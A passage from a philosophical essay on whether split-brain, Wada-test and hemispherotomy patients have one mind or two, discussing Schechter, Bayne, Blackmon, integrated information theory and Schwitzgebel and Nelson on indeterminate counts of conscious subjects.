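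She treats the finding that Pinto's patients could respond equally well with either hand similarly. Some direct coordination of movement probably survives the surgery, but below the level at which anybody forms an intention. R and L can each still decide for themselves, even if neither can finish much unless the other goes along with it. She also says that patients are completely unable to respond with the "wrong" hand only very early in recovery. In a 2025 paper whose abstract appears in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, she asks whether integrated control of movement could itself be a kind of conscious unity. She argues that any such unity would be quite unlike what philosophers usually mean by the word.

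Schechter doesn't say how much direct interaction it would take to make one mind. She says that the patients fall at different points between two thinkers in one body and one ordinary thinker, and that LB is closer to the "two" end. That makes "two" sound like the nearest whole number, which is not far from Nagel's view that no whole number is exactly right.

She replies that very little is known about how these patients behave in daily life. She found only one study, by Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie in 1985, who had an observer follow six patients for a few days and interviewed their families. All six behaved oddly in ways that seemed to be lasting effects of the surgery, and the researchers tentatively suggested that conflict between the hemispheres might explain some of this behavior. Patients complain of a left hand that unbuttons the shirt they are trying to button, or takes things off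 a supermarket shelf that they don't intend to buy. A poorly controlled hand might do these things without a second mind behind it. Still, Nagel rejected two minds mainly because these patients seemed so normal, and that impression came from people who had hardly observed their daily behavior. The impression also comes partly from the body, since someone with one face and one pair of eyes will look like one person however many minds they have.

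Schechter thinks her view has to explain one kind of unity in particular, which is that neither mind seems to have noticed the other. A patient whose left hand does something unexpected says "I didn't mean to do that." No patient tells the experimenter to ask the other mind. If L and R are two thinkers, her view must explain why L assumes that it is alone.

Schechter's explanation is that we normally use our bodies to tell ourselves apart from others. I feel one body from the inside and move it just by intending to, while I can only observe the others. L and R feel and move almost entirely the same body, so this method doesn't let either tell itself apart from the other. An occasional unwanted action wouldn't reveal the other's presence either. People struggling with an addiction may quit and relapse several times in a day, and they conclude that something is wrong with them, not that someone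 else shares their body. Callosotomy patients have also had years of seizures followed by brain surgery, which is enough to explain a hand that moves against their intentions.

She then uses the same fact to argue that the patient is one person. In her view, a person must be able to think of herself as someone whom others think about and judge. This ability makes it possible to be embarrassed in front of somebody. R can't feel shy in front of L, just as you can't feel shy in front of your left hand. Because L and R can't treat each other as separate people, they live as parts of one person.

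The explanation of why L doesn't notice R is convincing, but the inference that they are one person is weaker. Schechter allows that L and R could tell themselves apart on theoretical grounds, and the philosopher Luke Roelofs asked her what patients would think if they read about this. Suppose one did, and L began leaving notes for R. It would be odd if reading a philosophy book had turned one person into two. Schechter could reply that theoretical knowledge wouldn't give L and R the immediate sense of being distinct that persons have of one another. The answer affects only the number of persons, since there are two subjects on her account either way.

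### One stream that changes sides

Bayne agrees that either hemisphere can support consciousness but thinks they mostly don't do so at the same time. On his switch model, the patient has a single stream of consciousness whose contents come from one hemisphere or the other as attention shifts. She is conscious of KEY when her left hand picks out the key and of RING when she says "ring", but she is never conscious of both at once, so she never has two simultaneous experiences that she fails to combine.

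The main evidence comes from experiments that Jerre Levy and colleagues published in 1972. Levy's team showed patients composite pictures, such as the left half of one face joined to the right half of another, and asked them to name what they saw or point to a match. On the great majority of trials the patients gave a single response, and neither their words nor their expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. The team at first assumed that each hemisphere had consciously seen its own half. Levy later changed her mind, because if the hemispheres had seen different faces, one should sometimes have objected to the other's answer.

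What the patients reported also depended on the task. They favoured the right half of the picture when asked to speak or to match pictures by function, and the left half when asked to match by appearance. In a 1973 experiment by Teng and Sperry, six patients could report items on either side when only that side contained any, but missed a great many when both sides did.

Something similar happens in people with intact brains. In 1977 Milner and Dunne showed them composite faces for a tenth of a second, with a white strip covering the join. When they didn't notice that the halves differed, they reported one complete face. They tended to report the face whose half was on the right if they answered aloud, and the one whose half was on the left if they answered with the left hand. Bayne adds that the structures around the thalamus, deep in the middle of the brain, seem essential to consciousness,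 and that the surgery doesn't divide them. They might move consciousness from one side to the other.

Bayne suggests that patients don't notice these jumps because consciousness may rarely leave the left hemisphere outside the laboratory. He also points out that brain damage can leave patients unaware of its effects. Bisiach and Luzzatti asked patients who neglected the left side of space to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square with their backs to the cathedral. The patients left out the buildings on their left. When asked to imagine the square from the opposite end, they named the buildings they had omitted before and left out those they had named, and none of this bothered them. Bayne admits that his explanation is incomplete.

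Schechter rejects the switch model and holds that both halves have a point of view at the same time. She objects that one-mind accounts describe a patient who gradually gains access to more of what is in her own mind, but leave out the other consciousness that already had the information. This objection applies to the switch model, which in the KEY and RING trial describes how the stream arrives at "key" but leaves out whoever knew about the key all along.

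Her remarks on conflict also weaken Levy's argument from silence. Two agents who share a body have to put up with each other's actions to get anything done, so a lack of protest isn't good evidence that one of them is unconscious. And there is sometimes protest. Bayne and Chalmers mention patients whose right hand crosses out what the left hand has just written. (A single stream could do that too, if it changed sides between the writing and the crossing out.)

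The visual search experiment, in which both hemispheres seemed to search at once, is more awkward for Bayne. He can say that one of them was searching unconsciously. But he cites the complicated things the right hemisphere does as evidence that it isn't an automaton, and the more an unconscious hemisphere must be able to do for the switch model to hold, the less he can rely on that argument.

### Experiences together, access apart

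Bayne had earlier defended a different account with David Chalmers. They argued that the experiments reveal a failure of access unity, but that phenomenal unity may survive. The patient might experience both words together but be unable to use them together.

They support the distinction with a 1960 experiment by George Sperling on people with ordinary brains. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. When a tone then signalled which row to report, people got about 3.3 of its four letters right, whichever row it was. When they had to report everything, they managed about 4.5 of the twelve. Any one row was available, but not all three together. Nobody concludes that these people had three separate visual experiences, and many of them say they saw all the letters.

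Suppose that CAT appears on a callosotomy patient's left and DOG on her right, and that she writes with both hands at once behind a screen. Her left hand writes CAT while her right hand writes DOG. On Schechter's account, each word has its own subject. On Bayne's switch model, one hand must always be writing a word that nobody is experiencing at that instant. Bayne gets some support from a 1994 study by Pashler and others, who concluded that the separated hemispheres can't choose movements independently at the same time. Perhaps the choices alternate even though both hands keep moving.

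On Bayne and Chalmers's account, one subject sees CAT and DOG together, but each hand has access to only one of the words. If the subject were asked to write down with each hand how many words there were, both hands would presumably write "one". The subject would then be experiencing two words while denying it with both hands. Bayne and Chalmers accept this consequence. They say that people are often wrong about their own experience, and that brain damage could make them strikingly wrong.

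By 2008 Bayne had doubts about the comparison with Sperling's experiment. Sperling's subjects knew they had seen more than they could report, whereas callosotomy patients never say so. Sperling's result also reflects a limit on how much people can report at once, which can't explain why the left hand has access only to CAT, since DOG is no harder to write. Bayne and Chalmers had attributed the patient's limited access to a disconnection, which would explain this. But if so, Sperling's experiment shows only that access can fail while experience stays unified, and gives no reason to think this happens after a callosotomy.

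Bayne also came to find one argument on the other side highly plausible. If someone experiences A and experiences B, and has the two experiences together, then she has an experience of A and B. The patient gives no sign, in speech or with either hand, of having an experience of CAT and DOG, so she probably doesn't have the two experiences together. The argument isn't conclusive, because anybody's hand responses can conflict with what they say. In one type of experiment, people with intact brains had to press a key quickly if they saw a certain letter, which a second display then masked. They often pressed the correct key and then apologised for what they thought was a mistake.

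If one stranger had seen CAT and another, in a separate room, had seen DOG, they would have produced the same two sheets of paper, and nobody would suggest that anyone had experienced both words. The patient is different only if we already have reason to think that she is one subject. Bayne and Chalmers say they are assuming this for the sake of argument. Their main thesis, that all of a subject's experiences at a time go together, could be true even if she were two subjects. So the two-handed trial neither refutes nor supports their reading.

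### When the second mind begins

| Account | When the second mind begins | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Two minds, including Schechter's version | at the cut | enough direct interaction between the halves |
| Two minds only in experiments | at each conflicting stimulus | the halves' contents matching again |
| Right hemisphere as automaton, or with stray experiences | never | – |
| One mind with dissociated contents, including Bayne and Chalmers's version | never | – |
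| Switch model | never | – |
| Nagel's own conclusion | no date, because no whole number fits | – |

In Anna's case the signals stopped at nine, just as she was seeing different things on her left and right. Suppose instead that the screen and the window had both stayed blank until half past nine, and that her halves had gone on thinking alike until then. On Schechter's account, the second mind would still begin at nine. If a second mind requires conflicting contents, it would begin only at half past nine, when the message and the dog appeared. On the switch model, or if only her access to her experiences had divided, Anna would have had one mind all morning. On Nagel's view, it would at some point have stopped being correct to say that she had one mind, without ever becoming correct to say that she had two.

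## A hemisphere put to sleep or cut off entirely

In all the accounts of callosotomy patients, both hemispheres are awake and connected to the body. Doctors also have two ways of separating the hemispheres that leave only one working, one lasting a few minutes and the other permanent.

### One hemisphere asleep for a few minutes

Before operating on a patient with epilepsy, surgeons may need to know which hemisphere the patient relies on for speech and memory. In the Wada test, doctors find out by putting one hemisphere to sleep at a time. *Roles of fMRI and Wada tests in the presurgical evaluation* describes the usual method. A doctor threads a catheter from the groin to the internal carotid artery, which supplies one side of the brain, and injects 75 to 125 milligrams of the barbiturate amobarbital over five to ten seconds. The opposite side of the body goes limp, and slow waves appear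 in recordings from the injected hemisphere. Juhn Wada first gave such an injection in 1949 to stop a patient's seizures. The patient briefly lost the use of language, which led to the idea for the test.

When the hemisphere that controls speech is asleep, patients usually fall silent. *Brain lateralization and neural plasticity for musical and cognitive abilities* describes a musician who couldn't name objects or follow simple commands after an injection on the left, and whose language came back after six minutes and ten seconds. Some hospitals test both sides on the same day, so a patient may spend a few minutes with only the right hemisphere fully awake and, later, a few minutes with only the left. The philosopher James Blackmon points out that the drug normally reaches the areas fed by only two of the three main arteries on the injected side, so part of the drugged hemisphere usually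 stays awake. His *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016) bases an argument about ordinary minds on the test.

A Wada test includes a separation and a reunion, but unlike on Anna's morning, presumably only one half gathers any experiences in between. In one version of the test, staff show the patient eight items about 160 seconds after the injection and test memory for them at ten minutes, when the drug has largely worn off. Perrine, Donofrio and colleagues (1998), in *Interhemispheric memory transfer in the intracarotid amobarbital procedure*, tested 32 patients in a similar way, letting them answer in words or by pointing. They concluded that what one hemisphere had seen during the anaesthesia was available to the other once the drug cleared. So the rejoined patient can remember the period of separation, at least in part. This doesn't show that the memory moved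 across, since the hemisphere that had stayed awake may have supplied it when the experimenter asked.

Attitudes can change during the test too. *Differential Hemispheric Lateralization of Emotions and Related Display Behaviors* describes a man whose doctors had repeatedly missed his epilepsy. Before the injection he said, in an angry voice, that this had made him angry and frustrated. With his right hemisphere asleep, he said he had felt sorry for the people who had such trouble finding out what was wrong, and he denied any anger even when the interviewer prompted him. Afterwards he was angry again. One man who had temporarily lost access to some of his emotional memories would have said the same things, and a barbiturate can change anybody's mood, so the case doesn't show that a separate, milder person had been living in his left hemisphere.

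### A hemisphere cut off for good

In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy, mostly in children, by disconnecting the diseased cortex from the rest of the brain. They cut its links to the other hemisphere, as in a callosotomy, and also its links to the brainstem and to the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. They leave the tissue in the skull with its blood supply intact. It can no longer control movement or receive sensory signals, except that in some patients the olfactory bulb still sends it signals about smells.

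The patient lives on with the other hemisphere and can describe what that is like, but nobody can question the isolated one. If it still has experiences, it is what researchers call an "island of awareness", a conscious system with no input from the world and no way to act on it. Theodor Rüber, who studies these patients in Bonn, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that he imagines this existence would be something like dreaming.

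The best evidence about the isolated side comes from Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. They compared scalp EEG recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Seven of the children had a whole hemisphere disconnected, and three had only the rear part of one disconnected. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording, and the second took place 7 to 35 months after the operation. They were awake both times, and the researchers discarded any stretch of recording with signs of epileptic activity.

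After surgery, large waves with fewer than two cycles a second dominated the isolated cortex. The researchers also calculated the spectral exponent. The power of an EEG signal generally falls as frequency rises, and a graph of power against frequency, with logarithmic scales on both axes, gives roughly a straight line. The spectral exponent is the slope of that line. Doubling the frequency halves the power if the exponent is −1 and cuts it to a quarter if the exponent is −2, so a more negative exponent means a stronger tilt towards slow waves. Because the exponent measures the balance between slow and fast waves rather than their overall power, it is less sensitive to how much tissue the hemisphere has lost. It normally becomes more negative as people fall into deep sleep or go under an anaesthetic.

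The exponent of the disconnected cortex dropped in all ten children. The researchers compared the values with recordings from 44 children without neurological problems who had napped in a clinic. Before surgery, the diseased cortex had values between those of wakefulness and the lightest stage of sleep. Afterwards, its values were between those of the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. The other hemisphere stayed in the waking range throughout.

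That other hemisphere had also lost the signals from its opposite, so losing them doesn't seem to be what puts cortex into this state. Colombo and colleagues attribute the change to the loss of input from the lower brain. Evidence from callosotomy patients supports this explanation. Their hemispheres stay connected to the lower brain, and *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation* concludes that cutting the corpus callosum doesn't by itself allow one hemisphere to sleep while the other is awake.

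The isolated cortex isn't in ordinary sleep either. It produces no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves are smaller and longer than those of sleeping children.

Slow waves usually accompany unconsciousness, so the isolated cortex may not be conscious, but there are many exceptions. In studies that woke people repeatedly from non-REM sleep, they reported a dream after 12 to 45 percent of awakenings and no experience at all after 22 to 50 percent. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves in their EEG while awake and conscious. But the isolated cortex shows slow waves without spindles or a rise in fast activity, and in sleep studies that combination tends to precede reports of no experience. Scalp electrodes could still miss a small region that was behaving differently. The deeper difficulty is that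 researchers learned what these patterns indicate from people who could later describe their experience. Nobody has been able to check whether the patterns indicate the same thing in cortex that will never be able to report.

### A daydreaming network without a body

Brain scans seem at first to suggest the opposite. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) used functional MRI on 26 hemispherotomy patients and 24 healthy people. They looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream, remember or plan. The network's regions in the isolated hemisphere were intact enough to analyse in only eight of the patients.

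In those eight hemispheres, activity at the front and back of the network still rose and fell together about as much as in healthy people. There was no significant link with the network on the other side. Two of the patients had also been scanned before surgery, and in both, a single network spanning the hemispheres had become two separate ones.

In a healthy person, activity in certain other regions tends to fall when the default-mode network's activity rises. But these opposing links were much weaker in the isolated hemispheres, as they are in people under anaesthesia or with disorders of consciousness. Bauer and colleagues infer that if the isolated side is conscious at all, it is probably less so than a normal waking brain. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues came to a similar view in an earlier study of two young patients, *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization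 and lower level of consciousness* (2020), in which a computer classifier matched the isolated side to patients in a minimally conscious state.

Bauer's team describe default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. It is clearly not sufficient, since the network also persists in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and even in some comas. It is doubtful whether it is necessary, because psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while people are having vivid experiences. If it isn't, neither the presence nor the absence of the network is strong evidence about consciousness. The scans are also compatible with the EEG results, because functional MRI picks up changes over many seconds, and regions can stay synchronised on that scale while their neurons go through sleep-like slow waves. The eight patients in Bonn, aged 11 to 49 when scanned, also had different kinds of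 damage from the ten children in Milan.

Better tests exist. Researchers could stimulate the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its response is. This method can detect consciousness even in brains with strong slow waves. Where the smell pathway has survived, they could check whether the isolated side distinguishes familiar odours from unfamiliar ones.

On the present evidence the isolated hemisphere is probably unconscious or close to it, so a complete separation can occur without producing a second subject. For that, each part must also be able to sustain experience after the separation, and a hemisphere apparently needs its connections to the lower brain to do so. Had Anna's right hemisphere also lost its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, it would probably not have seen the dog or been annoyed about the bulbs, and nobody would be asking whether there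 were two of her. (The EEG evidence begins seven months after surgery, so it leaves open what happens in the first minutes or days.)

### Was the remaining mind there all along?

Blackmon argues from these procedures that even people who never have them have at least three minds. A patient whose right hemisphere is asleep is still conscious and can notice that things have changed. Blackmon takes the experience of losing a hemisphere to have two stages, first experiencing interaction with it and then experiencing the lack of that interaction. He argues that the whole brain can't have had the first experience, because it includes the hemisphere that is about to fall asleep, and a thing doesn't interact with, or become detached from, a part of itself in the relevant sense. So the left hemisphere, or something within it, must have had that experience, which means it was already conscious before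 the injection. The same reasoning applies to the right hemisphere when the left one is asleep, and the mind of the whole brain is the third.

The argument assumes that a thing's experiences depend only on its intrinsic physical properties, not on its surroundings. Two exact duplicates would then have the same experiences wherever they were. Many philosophers accept this assumption, although Blackmon says it's controversial.

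The weak step is the claim about who had the earlier experience. A patient who can't name a comb is comparing what she can do now with what she could do ten minutes ago. A single subject could make that comparison if her experience had depended on both hemispheres before and now depended on only one. People notice the loss of a finger, even though the finger was part of them. Blackmon replies that he means detachment from something other than oneself, and compares it to finding that your wallet is gone. But a wallet was never part of its owner, and the dispute is about whether the left hemisphere was already a separate experiencer. He grants that people with joined hemispheres can't report what it is like for one hemisphere to interact with the other.

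A related objection is that a hemisphere may be able to support a mind alone without always doing so. Either engine of a twin-engined plane may be able to keep it in the air, but when both are running there is still only one flight. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a recent account of how the hemispheres differ, holds that each contains enough to generate consciousness, but it still considers how the two contribute to one unified experience.

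Blackmon could answer by relying further on his assumption that experience depends solely on what a thing is like in itself. During a real Wada test, the left hemisphere isn't in the same state as before, because signals from the right have stopped arriving. But suppose a device fed it exactly the signals the right would have sent. The left hemisphere would then be working as it normally does, and the patient would presumably keep talking while her right hemisphere slept. Somebody would surely be conscious, and apart from the lower brain, only the left hemisphere would be awake. If Blackmon's assumption is right, the left hemisphere must also be conscious when the same signals come from a real right hemisphere.

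This version is much harder to resist, but one way is to give up the assumption. Integrated information theory does so, as Blackmon (2021) explains in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*. The theory identifies consciousness with having a maximum amount of integrated information, which is roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. Whether something has the maximum depends on what it is compared with. A left hemisphere could have less integrated information than the whole brain while the right is awake, but have the maximum when the right falls asleep. Blackmon objects that one of two physical duplicates could then be conscious while the other was not. That is odd, but someone might accept it to avoid hidden minds.

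The other way is to accept that the left hemisphere was conscious but deny that this makes an extra subject. On the narrow definition, a subject is a maximal set of experiences had together. If the left hemisphere's experiences before the injection were had together with those of the right, they belonged to one larger set, and there was one subject. Similarly, if a fire is burning across two logs and someone pulls one away, the remaining log was already burning, but there was one fire, not three. The number of subjects therefore depends on whether the experiences were unified, a question Blackmon deliberately sets aside. He says he would be content to call the brain regions he considers conscious "independent conscious" entities instead of minds. He does suggest that some parts of a reader's brain understand that they are helping to read a sentence and others don't, which would give the parts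 experiences of their own, but the Wada test provides no evidence of that.

Blackmon's argument also implies far more than three minds. People survive small strokes and the daily death of neurons, so by the same reasoning the brain without neuron 1 has a mind, the brain without neuron 2 has another, and so on into the billions. Nagel had warned that anyone who says ordinary people have two minds will have trouble knowing where to stop. Blackmon replies that we never knew how much brain tissue a mind requires, so his view creates no new uncertainty. That's fair, but he seems to be counting something other than points of view, because the brain without neuron 1 and the brain without neuron 2 share nearly every neuron and presumably nearly every experience.

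Blackmon presses the opposite worry about persons. If a hemisphere can be a person only while it is disconnected, he says, then persons must come and go as a Wada test proceeds. This follows only if the waking hemisphere is somebody new. If the patient herself depends first on two hemispheres, then on one, then on two again, nobody has arrived or left. (His extra minds also differ from the two persons who, on David Lewis's view, shared a life before a division, since Blackmon's exist even if no division ever happens.)

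Some critics might say that the mind belongs to the lower brain, which both hemispheres share and which the injections in a Wada test aren't meant to silence. Blackmon answers that this would make everything the prefrontal cortex does unconscious, and that no research supports it. The EEG findings suggest a more modest objection, that consciousness requires a hemisphere and its connections to the lower brain. If so, Blackmon's left and right minds would share a brainstem, much like Schechter's two thinkers, and neither hemisphere would have a mind by itself.

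If he is right that both hemispheres are conscious before surgery, hemispherotomy raises a moral problem. He worries that it could leave a conscious being in permanent solitary confinement. The slow waves make that less likely, but on his view they might mean the surgery ended a mind. He hopes the hemispheres surgeons disconnect are too damaged for much of a mind to be present.

### Puccetti's two minds

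The philosopher Roland Puccetti argued in the 1970s and 1980s that everyone has two minds from the start, one for each hemisphere. On his view, a callosotomy only stops the two minds from sharing information, which lets an experimenter tell them apart. He and Blackmon both infer what a hemisphere is doing when joined to the other from what it can do alone, but Blackmon adds a third mind for the whole brain. Puccetti would presumably count two minds before a Wada test, one while a hemisphere is anesthetized, and two again afterward.

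Puccetti's view doesn't have to explain how surgery could create a person. Its main difficulty is explaining how we see a whole scene. Someone with an intact callosum who looks at a red patch on the left and a green one on the right sees both and can say that they differ. If she has two minds, either each sees both patches or neither does. If neither does, it's puzzling that she can compare them so easily. Puccetti's defender can say that each does, because the callosum gives each hemisphere a copy of what the other receives. But then everyone would have nearly every visual experience twice, and no behaviour would reveal it.

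One mind drawing on both hemispheres explains the same behaviour without a second mind. This doesn't disprove Puccetti's view, since two minds with the same information and aims would behave like one. But he still has to infer the second mind from what a hemisphere can do alone. If he were right, Anna's hemispheres would have been two subjects at breakfast, and the return of signals at noon would restore communication between them without making them one.

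## Cutting the connection one fibre at a time

Puccetti holds that cutting the corpus callosum never changes the number of minds. Anyone who thinks that an ordinary brain has one subject, and that two separated, working halves would have two, has to explain what happens in between. The philosopher Michael Lockwood, in *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* (1994), describes trying to imagine being conscious while a surgeon severed the roughly 200 million fibres of his callosum one at a time. Nagel had used a similar series in 1971. The philosopher Luke Roelofs reverses the series, joining two separate conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject.

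The direction matters because a callosotomy leaves the lower brain undivided, and a hemisphere that loses its links to the lower brain apparently falls into something like sleep. So no real operation produces two awake hemispheres that share nothing. Lockwood came to suspect that the structures below would sustain some unity even if every callosal fibre were cut. Roelofs's two brains each have their own brainstem, so his series clearly has two subjects at one end.

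Schwitzgebel and Nelson list four possible descriptions of a series like this: the number of subjects stays the same throughout, there are never any subjects, the number changes suddenly at one fibre, or it changes without any sharp point.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the constant number and the absence of subjects as options for people with radical views. Roelofs holds one of these views, a form of panpsychism on which every collection of things, however scattered, is a conscious subject. On this view, the two brains together were already a subject before anybody joined them, and what changes gradually is which subjects are intelligent. Somebody who denies that anyone is conscious can say there were never any subjects. But a constant number is a less radical option in the cutting version. Puccetti counts two minds throughout, and Bayne's switch model gives one, at least while the lower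 brain is whole. Neither needs panpsychism. Only people who accept that there is one subject at one end and two at the other have to choose between a sudden and a gradual change.

### A jump at a single fibre

Integrated information theory, which Blackmon discussed in connection with hidden minds, gives the most developed account of a sudden change. Under its exclusion postulate, a system is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other system that overlaps with it. The whole brain therefore can't be conscious at the same time as the left hemisphere, which is part of it, but the two hemispheres can both be conscious because they don't overlap with each other.

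Suppose, with invented numbers, that each half of a brain always scores 10 and the whole scores 14 when the callosum is intact. Suppose too that each cut lowers the whole's score by 0.00000007, and that no other system in the brain ever scores as high as 10.

| Fibres cut | Score of the whole | Score of each half | What is conscious | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 10 | the whole | 1 |
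| 40,000,000 | 11.2 | 10 | the whole | 1 |
| 57,142,857 | 10.00000001 | 10 | the whole | 1 |
| 57,142,858 | 9.99999994 | 10 | each half | 2 |
| 100,000,000 | 7 | 10 | each half | 2 |
| 200,000,000 | 0 | 10 | each half | 2 |

The surgeon cuts more than a quarter of the fibres without changing the number of subjects. The next cut ends the subject that had the whole brain and begins two others, while nearly 143 million fibres go on carrying signals between them. Repairing that one fibre would bring the number back to one. So on this theory both division and reunion happen at an instant, and reunion can come long before the connection is fully restored. (If behaviour is any guide, the patient who passed every test with a centimetre of callosum suggests that a real jump would come much later in the series.)

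Schwitzgebel and Nelson object that these lines are implausibly sharp, since a tiny difference in structure can make an arbitrarily large difference to the number of subjects. The patient would talk and act almost exactly the same before and after the critical cut. A similarly tiny change could turn a system of a thousand equal units, each scoring just below the whole, from one subject into a thousand.

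Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised the theory, and Christof Koch say it predicts a sudden split as the callosum gradually weakens. Tononi and his colleagues defend the exclusion postulate partly by arguing that because any experience is definite, with certain contents and no others, the physical system behind it must have definite borders too. They also argue that if the whole brain already accounts for what happens next, counting the left half as another conscious system would count the same causes twice.

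A defender can add that which system has the highest score can change suddenly. If a shorter child is growing faster than a taller one, she overtakes the other at a particular moment, although neither child's height has jumped. This shows that gradual changes can produce a sharp one. But becoming the taller child changes nothing in the child herself, whereas the theory implies that a new experience begins in the left hemisphere when only the score of a larger system has changed.

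The argument from definiteness is not very strong either. If the left hemisphere had a narrower experience of its own while the whole brain was also conscious, that experience would be just as definite as the whole brain's, and neither subject could tell from its own experience that the other existed.

### Numbers that aren't whole, or aren't definite

Schwitzgebel and Nelson think a gradual change is more plausible on nearly any theory that explains consciousness by the structure of bodies and brains. One such theory is global workspace theory, which says that information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as those that handle speech, planning and memory. Suppose some information reaches 85 percent of those systems, or the systems form two clusters and some information reaches both while some reaches only one. It's hard to see why there should be an exact point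 at which one workspace becomes two.

A year earlier, Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Conscious Subjects Needn't Be Determinately Countable*, had grouped global workspace theory with integrated information theory as committed to a whole number of conscious subjects. Supporters of global workspace theory claim that a signal either stays local or "ignites" across the whole brain, which would leave few halfway cases. But this claim is about how actual brains behave, so it doesn't rule out joining two brains in a way that produces a halfway case.

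Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that, outside quantum physics, even changes that seem sudden, such as water freezing or an overloaded beam snapping, pass through intermediate states if you look closely enough. They add that anyone who insists there is always a whole number of subjects makes a very bold claim, because they have to rule out every possible way of joining two subjects that involves even a moment of indeterminacy.

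That seems right about the claim that subjects *must* come in whole numbers, but it is less decisive about human brains. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so losing one fibre could occasionally tip a large pattern of activity from one state into another, and the number of subjects might change with it. Somebody watching the brain's activity could in principle detect such a jump, whereas the invented example for integrated information theory has no matching jump in activity.

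The number of subjects can fall between one and two in two ways. It is indeterminate if no whole number is definitely correct, much as it may be neither definitely true nor definitely false that a man with thinning hair is bald. It is intermediate if the correct number is definitely a fraction, such as exactly 1.34. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue only that at least one of these can happen. In their experience, other philosophers mind indeterminacy less than fractions, and they concede that it isn't obvious what would make something 0.8 of a subject rather than some other fraction. But they have never seen a well-developed argument against fractional subjects from anyone who shares their general approach.

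They do describe how a fraction might be useful. If a workspace of size 1,000 made no subject and a workspace of size 2,000 made exactly one subject, sizes in between could get values between zero and one. Even then, it would be an open question whether the value should rise linearly with size.

A single fraction would often mislead when there are more than two possible subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a conscious AI system in orbit that runs 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. If the links among them are dense enough, there is plausibly one subject, and if they are sparse, there may be 201. Calling a case in the middle "101 subjects" would wrongly suggest that it resembled 101 people. They compare such a case to a complicated cloudscape, which is better described by how the clouds clump together than by a count.

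Indeterminacy faces an objection that definite fractions avoid. Some philosophers have argued that nothing at the most basic level of reality is vague, and some that phenomenal unity belongs to that level. If both are right, whether two experiences go together can't be vague, though their unity could still come in exact degrees. Schwitzgebel and Nelson, whose paper is inspired by Daniel Dennett, say he would have denied that phenomenal unity is basic.

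### Tiny Overlap and Massive Overlap

The number of subjects might also become unclear because two subjects share some experiences. In Schwitzgebel and Nelson's case of Tiny Overlap, two alien brains share a small piece of tissue. Each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share just one, the faint sound of a distant motor. Plausibly, these are two subjects with one experience in common.

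In Massive Overlap, the brains share a million experiences and differ in only two, a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right edge. Each dot is experienced together with everything except the other dot. This looks like one subject who is very slightly disunified. If the brains slowly fuse, turning Tiny Overlap into Massive Overlap, then somewhere in the middle neither "one" nor "two" seems definitely the correct number of subjects.

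Someone could reply that we can still count subjects, because two sets that share nearly all their members are still two sets. Counted this way, the aliens remain two subjects until the last difference between them disappears, when they become one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that this sudden change in number wouldn't be mysterious, because the experiences would have changed gradually. Similarly, if you write down the sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} and then erase the 1 and the 4, you go from naming two sets to naming one, though little has changed.

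They reject this way of counting because it gives two subjects in Massive Overlap, although the being in that case would function, and seem to itself, almost exactly like one. Schwitzgebel's earlier essay imagines a more extreme case, with two million numbered processes, and treats a process as conscious to the extent that others represent its state. If the processes form two isolated groups of a million, there are two subjects. If each process can instead represent any other within a million of its own number, counting every distinct group as a subject gives about two million subjects. The second arrangement has only about one and a half times as many connections as the first, which seems too small an increase to produce about a million times as many subjects.

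Schwitzgebel and Nelson count two subjects in Massive Overlap because they define a subject narrowly. They eventually suggest that "enough" unity might do instead of complete unity, and that there may be no single best way to draw the boundaries. The indeterminacy in the overlap cases may therefore be mostly about what to call a subject. Once you know which of the aliens' experiences go together, there doesn't seem to be a further fact to discover. But if two experiences can be only half unified, the experience itself would be unclear, however anyone defined "subject".

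### Can anyone imagine such a subject?

Suppose Marcel's experiences of the warm tea and the taste of the madeleine were only partly unified. People who try to imagine this tend to imagine the warmth together with a faint, hazy taste. But a faint taste can be fully unified with warmth, so they have imagined the wrong thing. It can seem that Marcel must either have the two experiences together or not.

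Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the request is contradictory, because it requires you to unite in one act of imagination two experiences that, by description, aren't fully unified. Nobody can imagine having Marcel's experience of tea jointly with the experience of another person, Odette, who is listening to a piano sonata. There is no such joint experience, and nobody infers from this that Marcel and Odette can't both exist. Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that a creature whose tentacles contain neurons only partly connected to its body might have half-unified experiences, which they call "dissy", and might also imagine them in a half-unified way. Our inability to do this would then be like our inability to imagine a bat's echolocation.

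This answers the objection that if we can't imagine something, it can't exist, but it gives no positive reason to believe in dissy experiences. With bats, we have a good deal of other evidence that there may be something to imagine. With dissy experiences, the reason to believe is the gradual series of cuts and the implausibility of a sudden jump at one fibre. Someone who finds it even less plausible that experiences could be half together can reasonably stay unconvinced.

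Schechter has different reservations. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she grants that callosotomy patients aren't clear cases of two minds, but she doubts that we should start by assuming the number is indeterminate. People may be unable to avoid assigning a thought to some thinker. Someone who officially declines to say how many minds a patient has will probably still picture one or two, and this will affect how they interpret the experiments. Schechter would prefer to make that picture explicit.

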